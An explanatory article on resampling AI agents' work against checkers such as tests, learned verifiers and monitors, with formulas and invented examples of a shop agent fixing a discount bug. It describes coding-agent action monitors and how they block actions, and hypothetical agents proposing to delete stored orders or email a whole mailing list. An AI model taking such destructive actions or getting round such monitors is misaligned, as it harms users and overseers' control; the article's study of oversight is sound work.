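# Resampling AI agents' work with tests, execution feedback, learned verifiers and monitors

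## How resampling against a checker works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor, a command line or a mail program, that carries out a task in a series of steps. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Resampling takes advantage of this variation by having the agent try more than once and using some procedure to decide which attempt to keep. Each attempt is called a candidate, and it can be an answer, a program, a code patch, a single action or a whole run. A checker is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. Resampling can help only if the agent produces a correct candidate at least sometimes and the checker can tell it from the wrong ones.

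The idea is older than language models. *A program structure for error detection and recovery* (Horning, Lauer et al., 1974) described a way to keep software working despite its remaining bugs, and *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) credits a 1975 paper with introducing it as the "recovery block". A recovery block contains an acceptance test and several versions of the same routine, called alternates. The program runs the primary alternate and then the test (Melliar-Smith, 1983, *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*). If the test fails, or the alternate crashes or exceeds its time limit, the program restores its earlier state and runs the next alternate. The alternates use different methods, whereas resampling usually draws every candidate from one model, which may repeat its mistakes.

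### What each checker reads, and when

Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that her discount code counted twice after she changed her order, and the shop asks an AI agent to fix the bug and then email her. In a typical run, the agent searches the code, edits a file, runs the program, and then writes and sends the email.

A monitor is a checker that watches the agent at work and triggers a retry or a correction when something looks wrong. It can step in before an action runs. Suppose that, to get a clean state for its experiments, the agent proposes a command that would delete the shop's stored orders. The monitor checks the command against the shop's request and blocks the command. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for Anthropic's coding agent. A classifier reviews each tool call in advance for destructive actions such as mass deletion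 of files. According to the documentation quoted there, the classifier also decides whether the action matches what the user asked for. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A separate agent approves or denies only those actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the closed environment in which Codex normally works.

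A monitor that acts this early has no result to check, and its designers may withhold earlier results too. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that Anthropic's classifier deliberately receives no tool output, so that hostile text in a file or a web page cannot manipulate it. In the shop's task, when the agent proposes to write "your problem is now fixed", such a monitor can compare the message with the request but not with any test output.

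Tests can be used once a patch exists and the program can run. A test gives the program a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, an order of 100 euros with a 10 percent discount code should still cost 90 after the order is changed once. Execution feedback is the broader term for everything that running a candidate reveals, including printed output, error messages, crashes and test results. A checker can use it to accept or reject a patch, and the agent can use it to repair one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes methods that generate many candidates and select one from methods that refine a single candidate, but notes that people combine the two in practice, which blurs the distinction. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and in this task they don't check the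 email.

A learned verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge whether a candidate is correct. It can read the finished patch, including lines that no test exercises, and the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's steps. The trajectory would show, for example, that the agent never ran the tests or that it emailed the customer before changing any code. A reward model gives each candidate a numerical score, and developers usually train it on human preferences or known outcomes. These categories overlap. For example, OpenAI trained a code reviewer that can search the whole repository and execute code, so its verdict on a patch may rest partly on execution feedback.

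Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978), in a survey of reliable computing, argued that a system's results should ideally be checked immediately before they leave it. Earlier checks inside the system avoid useless work, but they depend on the system's own algorithms and so may share its faults. For the shop, the work leaves the system when the email is sent. A verifier that reads the trajectory afterwards can still reject the run, but a second run cannot recall the email.

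### Two kinds of mistake

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong candidate and a false rejection when it turns down a correct one. A few checkers never make false acceptances. For example, a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof only if the proof is valid. Stroebl and colleagues call these oracle verifiers and contrast them with unit tests (small tests of individual functions) and language models acting as judges, both of which accept some wrong work.

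Melliar-Smith's report gives an example of what he considers a sensible acceptance test, for a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The test requires the output to be in ascending order and to have the same sum as the input. Comparing the two lists item by item would take more computation. But a faulty routine that turned the list 4, 1 into 2, 3 would pass.

After a false rejection, the agent draws again and loses mostly time and computation, which is why Stroebl and colleagues regard this error as less of a problem. A false acceptance ends the search, so resampling cannot correct it. Randell and colleagues had noticed much the same imbalance in error detectors. A false alarm uses up some of the capacity for recovery, but it cannot by itself make a system fail, and it is noticeable enough that engineers soon find the faulty detector. An error that the detector misses stays hidden. Melliar-Smith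 observes that a log of rejections will expose a test that turns down good results, while a test that accepts bad ones is harder to find. In the shop's case, a false rejection leads to another attempt at the patch, while a false acceptance leaves the bug in place and the customer gets an email saying it is gone.

"False positive" means opposite things in research on verifiers and in writing about monitors. Papers on verifiers count acceptance as the positive result, so for Stroebl and colleagues a false positive is a wrong candidate that passes. People who write about monitors count an alarm as the positive result. In *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, a newsletter article, a false positive is therefore a safe action that the classifier blocks, which is a false rejection. Monitor papers call the opposite error, allowing an unsafe action, a miss.

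In code review, "precision" and "recall" have the same meanings as for monitors, even when the reviewer is a learned verifier. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall in its reviewer, and therefore somewhat more false acceptance, reasoning that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool.

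### Three decision rules

A checker gives a verdict or a score, and a decision rule determines what to do with it. Suppose the agent would produce the four patches below, in this order, if the shop let it continue. The shop has ten tests and a learned verifier that scores each patch from 0 to 1. The figures are invented.

| Draw | What the patch does | Tests passed | Verifier's score | Correct? |
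|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crashes on any order without a discount code | 3 of 10 | 0.15 | No |
| 2 | Stops the double discount for percentage codes but not for fixed-amount codes | 10 of 10 | 0.91 | No |
| 3 | Removes the old discount before recalculating any order | 10 of 10 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 4 | Forbids customers to change discounted orders | 7 of 10 | 0.40 | No |

In threshold resampling, which many papers call rejection sampling, the agent draws candidates one at a time until the checker gives one a score that clears a threshold set in advance. The procedure keeps that candidate and discards the earlier ones. With a threshold of 0.8, the shop discards patch 1, keeps patch 2 and never draws the correct patch 3. Requiring a pass on all ten tests gives the same result, because none of the tests involves a fixed-amount code.

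Raising the bar makes the rule more selective and the search longer. How much the extra draws improve accuracy depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct candidates it accepts against the share of wrong ones as the bar moves. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROC-n-reroll* two practical drawbacks of the rule. The operator controls the number of draws only indirectly, by setting the bar, and the draws are hard to run in parallel.

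Best-of-n fixes the number of draws instead. The agent produces n candidates, the checker scores all of them, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie. The draws can run in parallel, and the compute needed is known beforehand. With n = 4 and the learned verifier as checker, the shop again gets patch 2. If the score is the number of passed tests, patches 2 and 3 tie, and the shop has an even chance of getting the right one. Dorner and colleagues note that Anthropic has used best-of-n in a "high compute" mode of its Claude 4 models.

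The order of the draws matters only for threshold resampling. If patch 3 had come before patch 2, resampling with a threshold of 0.8 would have returned the correct patch, while best-of-4 with the learned verifier would still have picked the wrong one. Stroebl and colleagues draw the underlying distinction between verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, and ranking, which compares candidates with each other.

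Retry on suspicion is the rule suited to a monitor. The agent draws one candidate and uses it unless the monitor flags it, in which case the agent draws another. For example, after finishing the patch, the agent proposes to send its apology to the shop's whole mailing list. The monitor flags the action, and on the second attempt the agent sends the apology only to the customer who complained. Designers differ on whether the monitor should also check the second attempt. If it does, the rule amounts to threshold resampling with a threshold so low that most first candidates meet it.

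A monitor that flags one action in twenty therefore adds only about 5 percent to the number of draws. However, the rule misses every error that does not look suspicious, including patch 2.

A new attempt often depends on the previous one. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent keeps its place in the task and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. This can help if the block steers the agent away from its mistake. The focus here is on accidental errors, but researchers have also studied retrying when a model's work looks suspicious as a safeguard against deliberate misbehavior.

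### Coverage and the accuracy of what the checker selects

Three quantities describe how well resampling against a checker works. Base accuracy is the chance that a single candidate for a given task is correct. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one sampled candidate is correct. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of tasks for which the checker selects a correct candidate.

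Coverage and best-of-n accuracy can differ widely, as the four patches show. One patch is correct, so the shop's task counts as a success for coverage. Best-of-4 with the learned verifier selects patch 2, which is incorrect, so the same task counts as a failure for best-of-n accuracy. If an agent's results on a hundred tasks all followed this pattern, coverage would be 100 percent and best-of-4 accuracy would be zero. Picking a patch at random would be right a quarter of the time, so in this extreme case the checker makes the results worse.

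Coverage also rises with the number of draws, regardless of the checker's quality. At a base accuracy of 25 percent, four independent draws include a correct candidate about 68 percent of the time, and twenty draws include one more than 99 percent of the time. Stroebl and colleagues attribute part of the enthusiasm for resampling to coverage, which earlier experiments found to grow predictably over several orders of magnitude of sampling. But Dorner and colleagues stress that best-of-n accuracy equals coverage only if the checker is perfect. With a flawed checker, more draws also give wrong candidates more chances to earn a very high score. With enough draws, the true quality of the selected candidate can fall while its score still rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

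### When every candidate fails

Now suppose the shop sets its threshold at 0.95. None of the four patches meets it, and the shop needs a policy for what to do next, because the agent can't keep sampling new patches forever.

It can return the least bad candidate. Best-of-n does this automatically, because it picks the highest score however low that is, and threshold resampling can do it after reaching a limit on draws. Here the shop would still install patch 2, so the higher threshold would only have increased its bill.

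A system that resamples until a program passes the tests can abstain if none does, leaving the original program unchanged and reporting no fix. Whether abstaining is better depends on how much harm a wrong patch would do. Stroebl and colleagues included this trade-off in their experiments on short programming problems. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points depending on the setting, and a search that found no passing program scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, returning a program scores better on average than abstaining only if the program is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. Plain best-of-n cannot abstain, so a team especially worried about wrong patches would have to add a minimum score for accepting a program.

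The system can also hand the decision to a higher level or to a person. In a recovery block, if the last alternate fails the test, the whole block counts as failed and the larger block around it attempts its own recovery. Today's coding agents pass the problem to a person. According to the newsletter account of Claude Code's auto mode, the system halts and asks the developer for permission after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. In Codex, according to OpenAI's documentation, a user can approve one denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewing agent also examines the retry and may deny it again.

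Handing candidates to a person too often defeats the purpose, because the person then also lets wrong ones through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users who had to confirm every command. Over time, they stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

Sometimes the checker returns no result. Melliar-Smith treats an acceptance test that fails to finish as a failure of the enclosing block, so the program goes back further and retries from there. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

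## What the mathematics says about imperfect checkers

The accuracy of threshold resampling and the number of candidates it draws depend on three numbers. The base accuracy, π, is the chance that a single candidate for the task is correct. T is the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, so 1 − T is the false rejection rate. F, the false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts.

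### Accuracy and cost of threshold resampling

Suppose the shop's agent writes 1,000 patches for one bug and 30 percent of them are correct. The checker accepts 90 percent of correct patches and 10 percent of wrong ones, so it accepts 270 of the 300 correct patches and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Of the 340 accepted patches, 79 percent are correct. This is also the accuracy of threshold resampling, which returns the first patch that passes. Because 34 percent of patches pass, the agent writes about 2.9 patches on average to get one that passes.

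In general, a draw is correct and passes with probability πT, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − π)F. This gives two formulas:

accuracy = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

expected number of draws = 1 / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the same checker is used on a harder bug, for which only 5 percent of patches are correct. Out of 1,000 patches, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. The checker's error rates haven't changed, but accuracy among accepted patches drops to 32 percent because wrong patches now outnumber correct ones 19 to 1. The search takes about 7.1 draws on average.

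Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by T/F, the checker's pass rate for correct candidates divided by its pass rate for wrong ones, which is 9 here. Odds of 3 to 7 on the easier bug become 27 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 on the harder bug become 9 to 19. A stricter checker with T = 0.45 and F = 0.05 would give the same accuracy but take twice as many draws. If T falls to 0.45 while F stays at 0.1, accuracy on the easier bug falls from 79 to 66 percent. False rejections can therefore lower accuracy as well as add time, because each extra draw is another chance for a wrong patch to pass.

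Real checkers differ widely in these rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It also cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. At a base accuracy of 30 percent, the formulas give 52 percent accuracy after an average of 2.1 draws with the language model, and 93 percent after an average of 5.1 draws with the reward model. The comparison is rough because researchers made the wrong answers in the reward model's test by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot.

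These figures assume that the agent keeps drawing until a candidate passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the chance of success with at most N draws. It is the accuracy above multiplied by the chance that at least one of the N candidates passes. With a limit of four draws, the shop gets a correct patch 64 percent of the time for the easier bug and 15 percent for the harder one. With ten draws, the figures are 78 and 25 percent. More draws cannot raise these rates above 79 and 32 percent, the ceiling on accuracy for this checker at this setting.

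With a limit of one draw, the checker lowers success on the easier bug from 30 to 27 percent, because it rejects some correct patches and the agent cannot replace them. Iyengar found the same effect in data from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues from real projects. When the agent had only one run per issue, requiring a learned verifier's score of at least 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

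Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between the ceiling and base accuracy the "verifier gain". For the shop's two bugs it is 49 and 27 points. They tested whether it predicts real improvements by running all 144 solver-verifier pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted and measured gains correlated considerably more strongly at ten attempts than at three, as expected, since the ceiling is a limit for long searches. Estimating the verifier gain takes only one round of checking and no resampling.

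### What happens as the bar rises

When a checker gives scores, T and F depend on the passing score the shop chooses. The ROC curve shows every available pair, with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis. If the passing score is so low that everything passes, both rates are 1, which is the top-right corner. Raising the passing score moves the point along the curve toward the bottom left. Accuracy depends on T/F, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point.

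Consider three invented verifiers for the easier bug, with a base accuracy of 30 percent. At a moderate bar, all three have T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. They differ only in how they score the patches above that bar:

| Average draws | Scores above the bar carry no information | 40% of correct patches outscore every wrong one | 2% of wrong patches outscore every correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
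| 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2.9 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| 8.3 | 79% | 100% | 73% |
| 20 | 79% | 100% | 60% |
| 71 | 79% | 100% | 0% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches mπ / (mπ + 1 − π) as the bar rises, where m is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. In the first column the slope is 9, so accuracy stays at 79 percent while the number of draws grows. In the last column the curve starts out flat because only wrong patches get the highest scores, so m is 0 and accuracy falls to zero. In the middle column the curve starts above the origin because some correct patches score higher than every wrong one, so the shop can reach 100 percent accuracy in about 8.3 draws.

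The slope at the other end of the curve, where the bar is very low, determines the early gains. These gains depend on whether the few rejected candidates are mostly wrong. If they are all wrong, accuracy at first rises by π for each additional draw. If the checker rejects correct and wrong candidates at the same rate, accuracy doesn't rise.

A shop that had tested the three verifiers only up to 2.9 draws could not have told them apart. Dorner and colleagues show that this problem is general. Whatever accuracy a shop measures up to a given budget, accuracy at larger budgets could still fall to zero or rise to 100 percent, depending on the checker. They prove a similar result for best-of-n. To forecast performance at a large budget, the shop would need to know how many of the very highest-scoring patches are correct, and a small trial contains few such high-scoring patches.

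The decline in the last column is overoptimization. Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, overoptimization can occur only if the ROC curve is not concave. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, so a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being correct. The first two verifiers have concave curves and the third does not. With a concave curve, raising the bar or increasing n may stop improving accuracy but cannot reduce it. Accuracy still can't be forecast, because it may level off or keep rising to 100 percent.

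A set of tests that only passes or fails each patch has a concave curve as long as it accepts correct patches at least as often as wrong ones. Drawing more patches against such tests on a single task therefore cannot make the accepted ones less accurate. Checkers that assign scores carry more risk. Iyengar examined Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker verifiers, by picking the answer with the highest combined score. On MATH-500, this gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with roughly 81 percent when language-model judges chose the answer. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43 percent, less than a single judge call achieved.

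### Why best-of-n costs more for the same accuracy

Best-of-n fails when a wrong candidate gets the highest score. Take one of the n candidates and suppose it is wrong, which has probability 1 − π. Let F now stand for the share of wrong candidates that would score higher than this one. It wins only if each of the other n − 1 candidates scores lower, and each does so with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

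The first term covers another wrong candidate with a lower score, and the second covers a correct candidate with a lower score. F is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and any of the n candidates could be the false winner. Averaging over F and adding up the n cases gives the formula of Dorner and colleagues:

best-of-n accuracy = 1 − (1 − π) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF

If the checker is perfect, T(F) is always 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ, the chance that at least one candidate is correct. For best-of-2, the only feature of the curve that matters is the area under it, the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. This area is 0.9 in the first column of the table, so best-of-2 is correct 47 percent of the time. Threshold resampling with the same verifier and an average of two draws is correct 55 percent of the time.

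Dorner and colleagues prove that with a concave curve, threshold resampling always does at least as well as best-of-n at the same average number of draws. With an average of n draws, threshold resampling accepts only the top-scoring 1/n of the candidates the agent could produce, and it returns each of these equally often. Best-of-n returns the very highest scorers just as often, but it returns the others in this top group less often because a better candidate may beat them. It sometimes returns a candidate from outside the top group instead, because none of its n draws falls inside it, which happens about 37 percent of the time for large n. If higher scores never go with a lower chance of being correct, returning these lower-scoring candidates instead cannot improve the results.

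Best-of-n always draws n candidates, so it continues after finding an excellent one and stops even if all n are poor. With a perfect checker and a base accuracy of 30 percent, threshold resampling is always right and needs 3.3 draws on average, whereas best-of-4 is right 76 percent of the time.

The advantage disappears at large budgets. As n grows or the acceptance threshold rises, both rules return candidates from an ever smaller range of top scores, so both approach the limit set by the slope at the origin. A team that plans to draw many candidates anyway may therefore reasonably prefer best-of-n, which makes a fixed number of draws and can run them in parallel.

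Dorner and colleagues tested these results with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, which answered grade-school word problems from GSM8K and questions from MATH-500. Models from the same families, sometimes including the one that had written the answers, served as verifiers. They reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each of a handful of GSM8K questions, estimated the verifiers' ROC curves, and found that the predicted accuracies closely matched simulated runs of both rules. In one case with a small Llama model writing the answers, threshold resampling consistently beat best-of-n with the same compute even though one verifier's curve was not quite concave, and the prediction errors stayed below one percentage point. Because the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curves and to simulate the runs, the close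 match supports the formulas but does not show that a team could forecast accuracy from a small sample.

They also ran both rules on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers and two larger Qwen3 models as verifiers. They capped threshold resampling at 25 draws and counted a search as wrong if it found no acceptable answer. On both sets, threshold resampling did better at the same average budget, and the gap closed as the budget grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed the same at low budgets but differed noticeably at higher ones. These are small models answering short mathematics questions, so the results support the theory but don't show how large the differences would be for an agent that takes many steps.

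### Monitors and selectors use opposite ends of the curve

Dorner and colleagues suggest training different verifiers for different budgets. They do not discuss monitors, but their analysis implies that a checker can be good at monitoring and poor at picking the best of many attempts, or the reverse. A monitor that flags one action in twenty accepts almost everything, which puts it near the top-right corner of its ROC curve. To work well there, the actions it scores worst must be mostly wrong. A verifier that picks one patch out of a hundred works near the bottom-left corner, where the patches it scores best must be mostly correct.

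Suppose a monitor recognizes only blatant errors. It flags 40 percent of wrong actions (T) and 1 percent of correct ones (F), and it cannot distinguish among the rest. The agent gets 90 percent of its actions right (π). Whenever the monitor flags an action, the agent makes one new attempt, which is not checked. The final action is correct if the first attempt is correct and passes, or if the monitor flags the first attempt and the second is correct. Adding the probabilities of these two cases and subtracting π gives the gain in accuracy, π(1 − π)(T − F). Here accuracy rises from 90 to 93.5 percent, which removes about a third of the errors with only 5 percent more attempts.

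The same checker would barely help with the harder bug, where 5 percent of patches are correct. It accepts 99 percent of correct patches and 60 percent of wrong ones, so threshold resampling would select a correct patch only 8 percent of the time. Drawing more patches wouldn't raise that rate, because the checker's scores don't distinguish correct patches from wrong ones among those that pass.

Suppose a verifier recognizes only outstanding work. It gives its top score to 40 percent of correct candidates and to no wrong ones, and scores the rest at random. Sampling until a candidate gets the top score would always produce a correct patch for the harder bug, after 50 draws on average. As a monitor that flags the same share of actions, 5 percent, the verifier would raise accuracy only from 90 to 90.3 percent, because most flagged actions would be correct.

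A single number such as the area under the curve is therefore a poor predictor of how well a checker will do either job. The right acceptance threshold also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Iyengar built a planning method that chooses the threshold from a small labeled trial. On the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, the method used no verifier when the agent had one run, a lenient threshold for two runs and a stricter one for four or more.

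### Why false acceptances accumulate

For any single task, the chance that an accepted patch is wrong is the same on every draw. Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, that chance rises with later draws, because the easy tasks get accepted patches first and the remaining draws are mostly for harder tasks.

Suppose the shop has 100 bugs. For 50 of them the agent's base accuracy is 90 percent, and for the other 50 it is 1 percent. The tests accept every correct patch and 5 percent of wrong ones. The agent tries each bug until a patch passes, with these average results:

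| Draw | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Wrong share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 45.5 | 2.7 | 6% |
| 2nd | 4.7 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 3rd | 0.8 | 2.2 | 72% |
| 10th | 0.3 | 1.4 | 83% |

By the third draw, almost all the remaining bugs are hard ones, and for those each draw is about five times as likely to produce a wrong patch that passes as a correct one. Draws four to ten add about 2.5 correct patches and 12 wrong ones. A dashboard that counted passing patches would still show steady progress, because it would count the wrong ones too.

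Stroebl and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why, in their experiments with short programming problems, the share of wrong programs among those accepted grew with the number of attempts. This result looks odd at first, since a new draw does not depend on earlier ones. Many of the problems were easy, many were hard and few were in between.

The number of attempts a task needed is evidence about whether the patch that finally passed is correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) quantifies this for tasks whose first accepted answer comes on the Nth attempt. If the checker accepts every correct answer and a share F of wrong ones, and the task's pass rate is estimated at 1/N, the expected share of accepted answers that are wrong is (N − 1)F / (1 − F). With F at 5 percent, this is about 5 percent for a task that needed two attempts and 47 percent for one that needed ten. At twenty attempts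 it reaches 100 percent, because a checker with this error rate would pass one answer in twenty even if all of them were wrong. When human experts regraded accepted answers for the paper, the share of wrong ones also rose with the number of attempts needed.

### When another attempt pays

Whether the shop should try again depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. Let a correct patch be worth 1, let a wrong patch that passes cost c, and let an unfixed bug count as 0. The next attempt produces a correct, accepted patch with probability πT and a wrong, accepted one with probability (1 − π)F. If the checker rejects it, the shop is back where it started. Leaving aside the cost of computation, another attempt pays only if

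πT > c(1 − π)F.

For an easy bug with π = 0.9, and with T = 1 and F = 0.05, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.005c. The attempt is worthwhile unless a wrong patch does at least 180 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For a hard bug with π = 0.01, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.0495c. The attempt is then worthwhile only if c is below about 0.2, meaning that the shop considers the harm from a wrong patch to be less than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one. If computation is expensive, the difference between the two sides must also exceed the cost of a draw.

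The rule is equivalent to a minimum base accuracy of cF / (T + cF). With these tests, the shop needs a base accuracy of about 5 percent if a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, 17 percent if it does four times as much harm, and 33 percent if it does ten times as much. Halving the false acceptance rate lowers this minimum about as much as halving the harm of a wrong patch.

The inequality does not depend on the number of attempts already made, so if the shop knew π exactly, it would either continue until a patch passed or never start. In practice it doesn't, and each rejection makes it more likely that the bug is hard. For the 100 bugs in the table, with c = 1, a second draw is worthwhile because it adds 4.7 correct patches and 2.4 wrong ones. A third is not, because it adds 0.8 correct patches and 2.2 wrong ones. With c = 4, the shop should stop after one draw.

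Stroebl and colleagues set up a model of this kind with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They treat 58 percent of the problems as easy, with a base accuracy of 87 percent, and the rest as hard, with a base accuracy of 13 percent. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to stop after three attempts if the harm from a wrong program is 0.7 times the value of a correct one, after two if the harm equals the value, and after one if it is twice the value. When the harm is ten times the value, the best number of attempts is zero for almost every model they considered.

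Giving up early also frees computation for other tasks. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability π and k attempts have already been made, one more adds π(1 − π)ᵏ to the chance of solving it. This gain is largest for tasks of intermediate difficulty and close to zero for hopeless ones. On the hardest set of tasks, a policy that used a related model's past results to guess which tasks were solvable raised the share solved from 14 to 27 percent. But the policy relied on a checker to confirm successes. It kept its advantage when the checker rejected 20 percent of correct solutions, but lost nearly all of it when the checker accepted 5 percent of incorrect ones.

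False acceptances can occasionally help when problems share a budget of attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports simulations in which one policy spent too long on hard problems. At intermediate budgets, this policy solved more problems when the checker made some false acceptances, because these ended hopeless searches and left more attempts for other problems. A limit on attempts per problem would save the same computation without returning wrong answers.

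### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that every draw for a task is independent and has the same chance of success. This is roughly true of fresh runs from the same starting point, but not of a retry that continues from a blocked action, for which the formulas' results could be too high or too low.

A more common mistake is to apply them to an average over tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96 percent. The measured solve rates give 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair of models, assuming independent failures predicted a 5-point gain from mixing them,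 but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

Repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent evidence either. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and left overall success almost unchanged. On GPQA, the same change reduced that share by about a quarter and improved the results. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading judges amount to only about two independent votes.

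T and F also depend on the combination of checker, task and model. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved problems more accurately were more prone to accept wrong answers when checking their own work or that of models from the same family, but not when checking other families' work. In Iyengar's data, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a smaller one's when both were held to the same threshold. The pattern disappeared when the threshold was adjusted separately for each Llama model, an adjustment that tests don't allow. A team that upgrades its agent should therefore measure its verifier again.

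An average T can hide tasks on which the checker rejects every candidate. Stroebl and colleagues mentioned this possibility but considered it unclear whether it arises in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates programs that language models write to check agents' work, found that checkers that rejected every candidate on their task accounted for 88 to 96 percent of all false rejections. A T of 0.7 could mean that the checker misses 30 percent of correct candidates on every task, which resampling can make up for, or that it rejects everything on 30 percent of tasks, where no number of draws will help.

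The formulas treat every outcome as either right or wrong. A patch can fix the bug but slow the shop's website, or fix it for most customers but not all. When quality varies by degree, the condition for overoptimization no longer applies as stated, which matters for reward models trained on human preferences.

Finally, some tasks are beyond the model. In Iyengar's data, all 175 agent systems failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. If π, the chance that a candidate is correct, is zero, every accepted candidate is wrong. If the checker accepts 5 percent of wrong candidates (F = 0.05), a search without a limit returns a wrong patch after 20 draws on average. The chance of accepting a wrong patch is about 10 percent if the search stops after two draws and 64 percent if it stops after 20.

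## Experiments with tests as the checker of programs

To measure how often tests accept wrong programs, researchers need a stricter standard to check the accepted programs. Most such experiments therefore use two checkers. The first, such as a handful of tests, selects a program from the candidates. The second, a larger set of tests not used in the selection, grades that program. If researchers used the same tests for both steps, they would count every accepted wrong program as a success, and the measured false acceptance rate would always be zero.

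### Gains from drawing more programs

The experiments behind much of the enthusiasm for resampling judged programs only by whether they passed tests. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem and counted the problems that at least one candidate solved. Their software tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that each need a change to a single file. Each candidate for these tasks was a complete run in which the agent searched and edited the code over many steps. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one run each. With 250 runs each, it solved 56 percent at least once, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent.

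Some very weak models gained too. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of the problems with one program per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000. But eight models from the Pythia family, which had seen less code in training, solved none of them with 10,000 programs per problem.

Measuring coverage on a single batch of draws would give a noisy figure, so the researchers averaged over all possible batches. Suppose an agent makes 10 runs at an issue and 2 of them pass. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10 runs, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance that 3 runs include a success is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. With N runs of which C pass, the formula is

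pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

and coverage is the average of this figure over all tasks. For most models and tasks, coverage grew roughly as exp(a·kᵇ), where k is the number of draws and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in draws often added a similar number of percentage points.

Several runs of a cheap model could also cost less than one run of an expensive model. At 2024 prices, five runs per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total. With the same tools, one run per issue solved 24.0 percent for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7 percent for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison overstates the advantage of resampling, because it used the benchmark's own tests to choose among the five runs. Such tests come with the eventual fix, so a developer with an open issue rarely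 has them.

Without tests, most of the gain disappeared. On problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 answers per problem to 98.4 percent with 10,000. The researchers tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent of problems answered correctly. With 10,000 answers per problem, the model had produced a correct answer that the selection method failed to choose on more than half of the problems.

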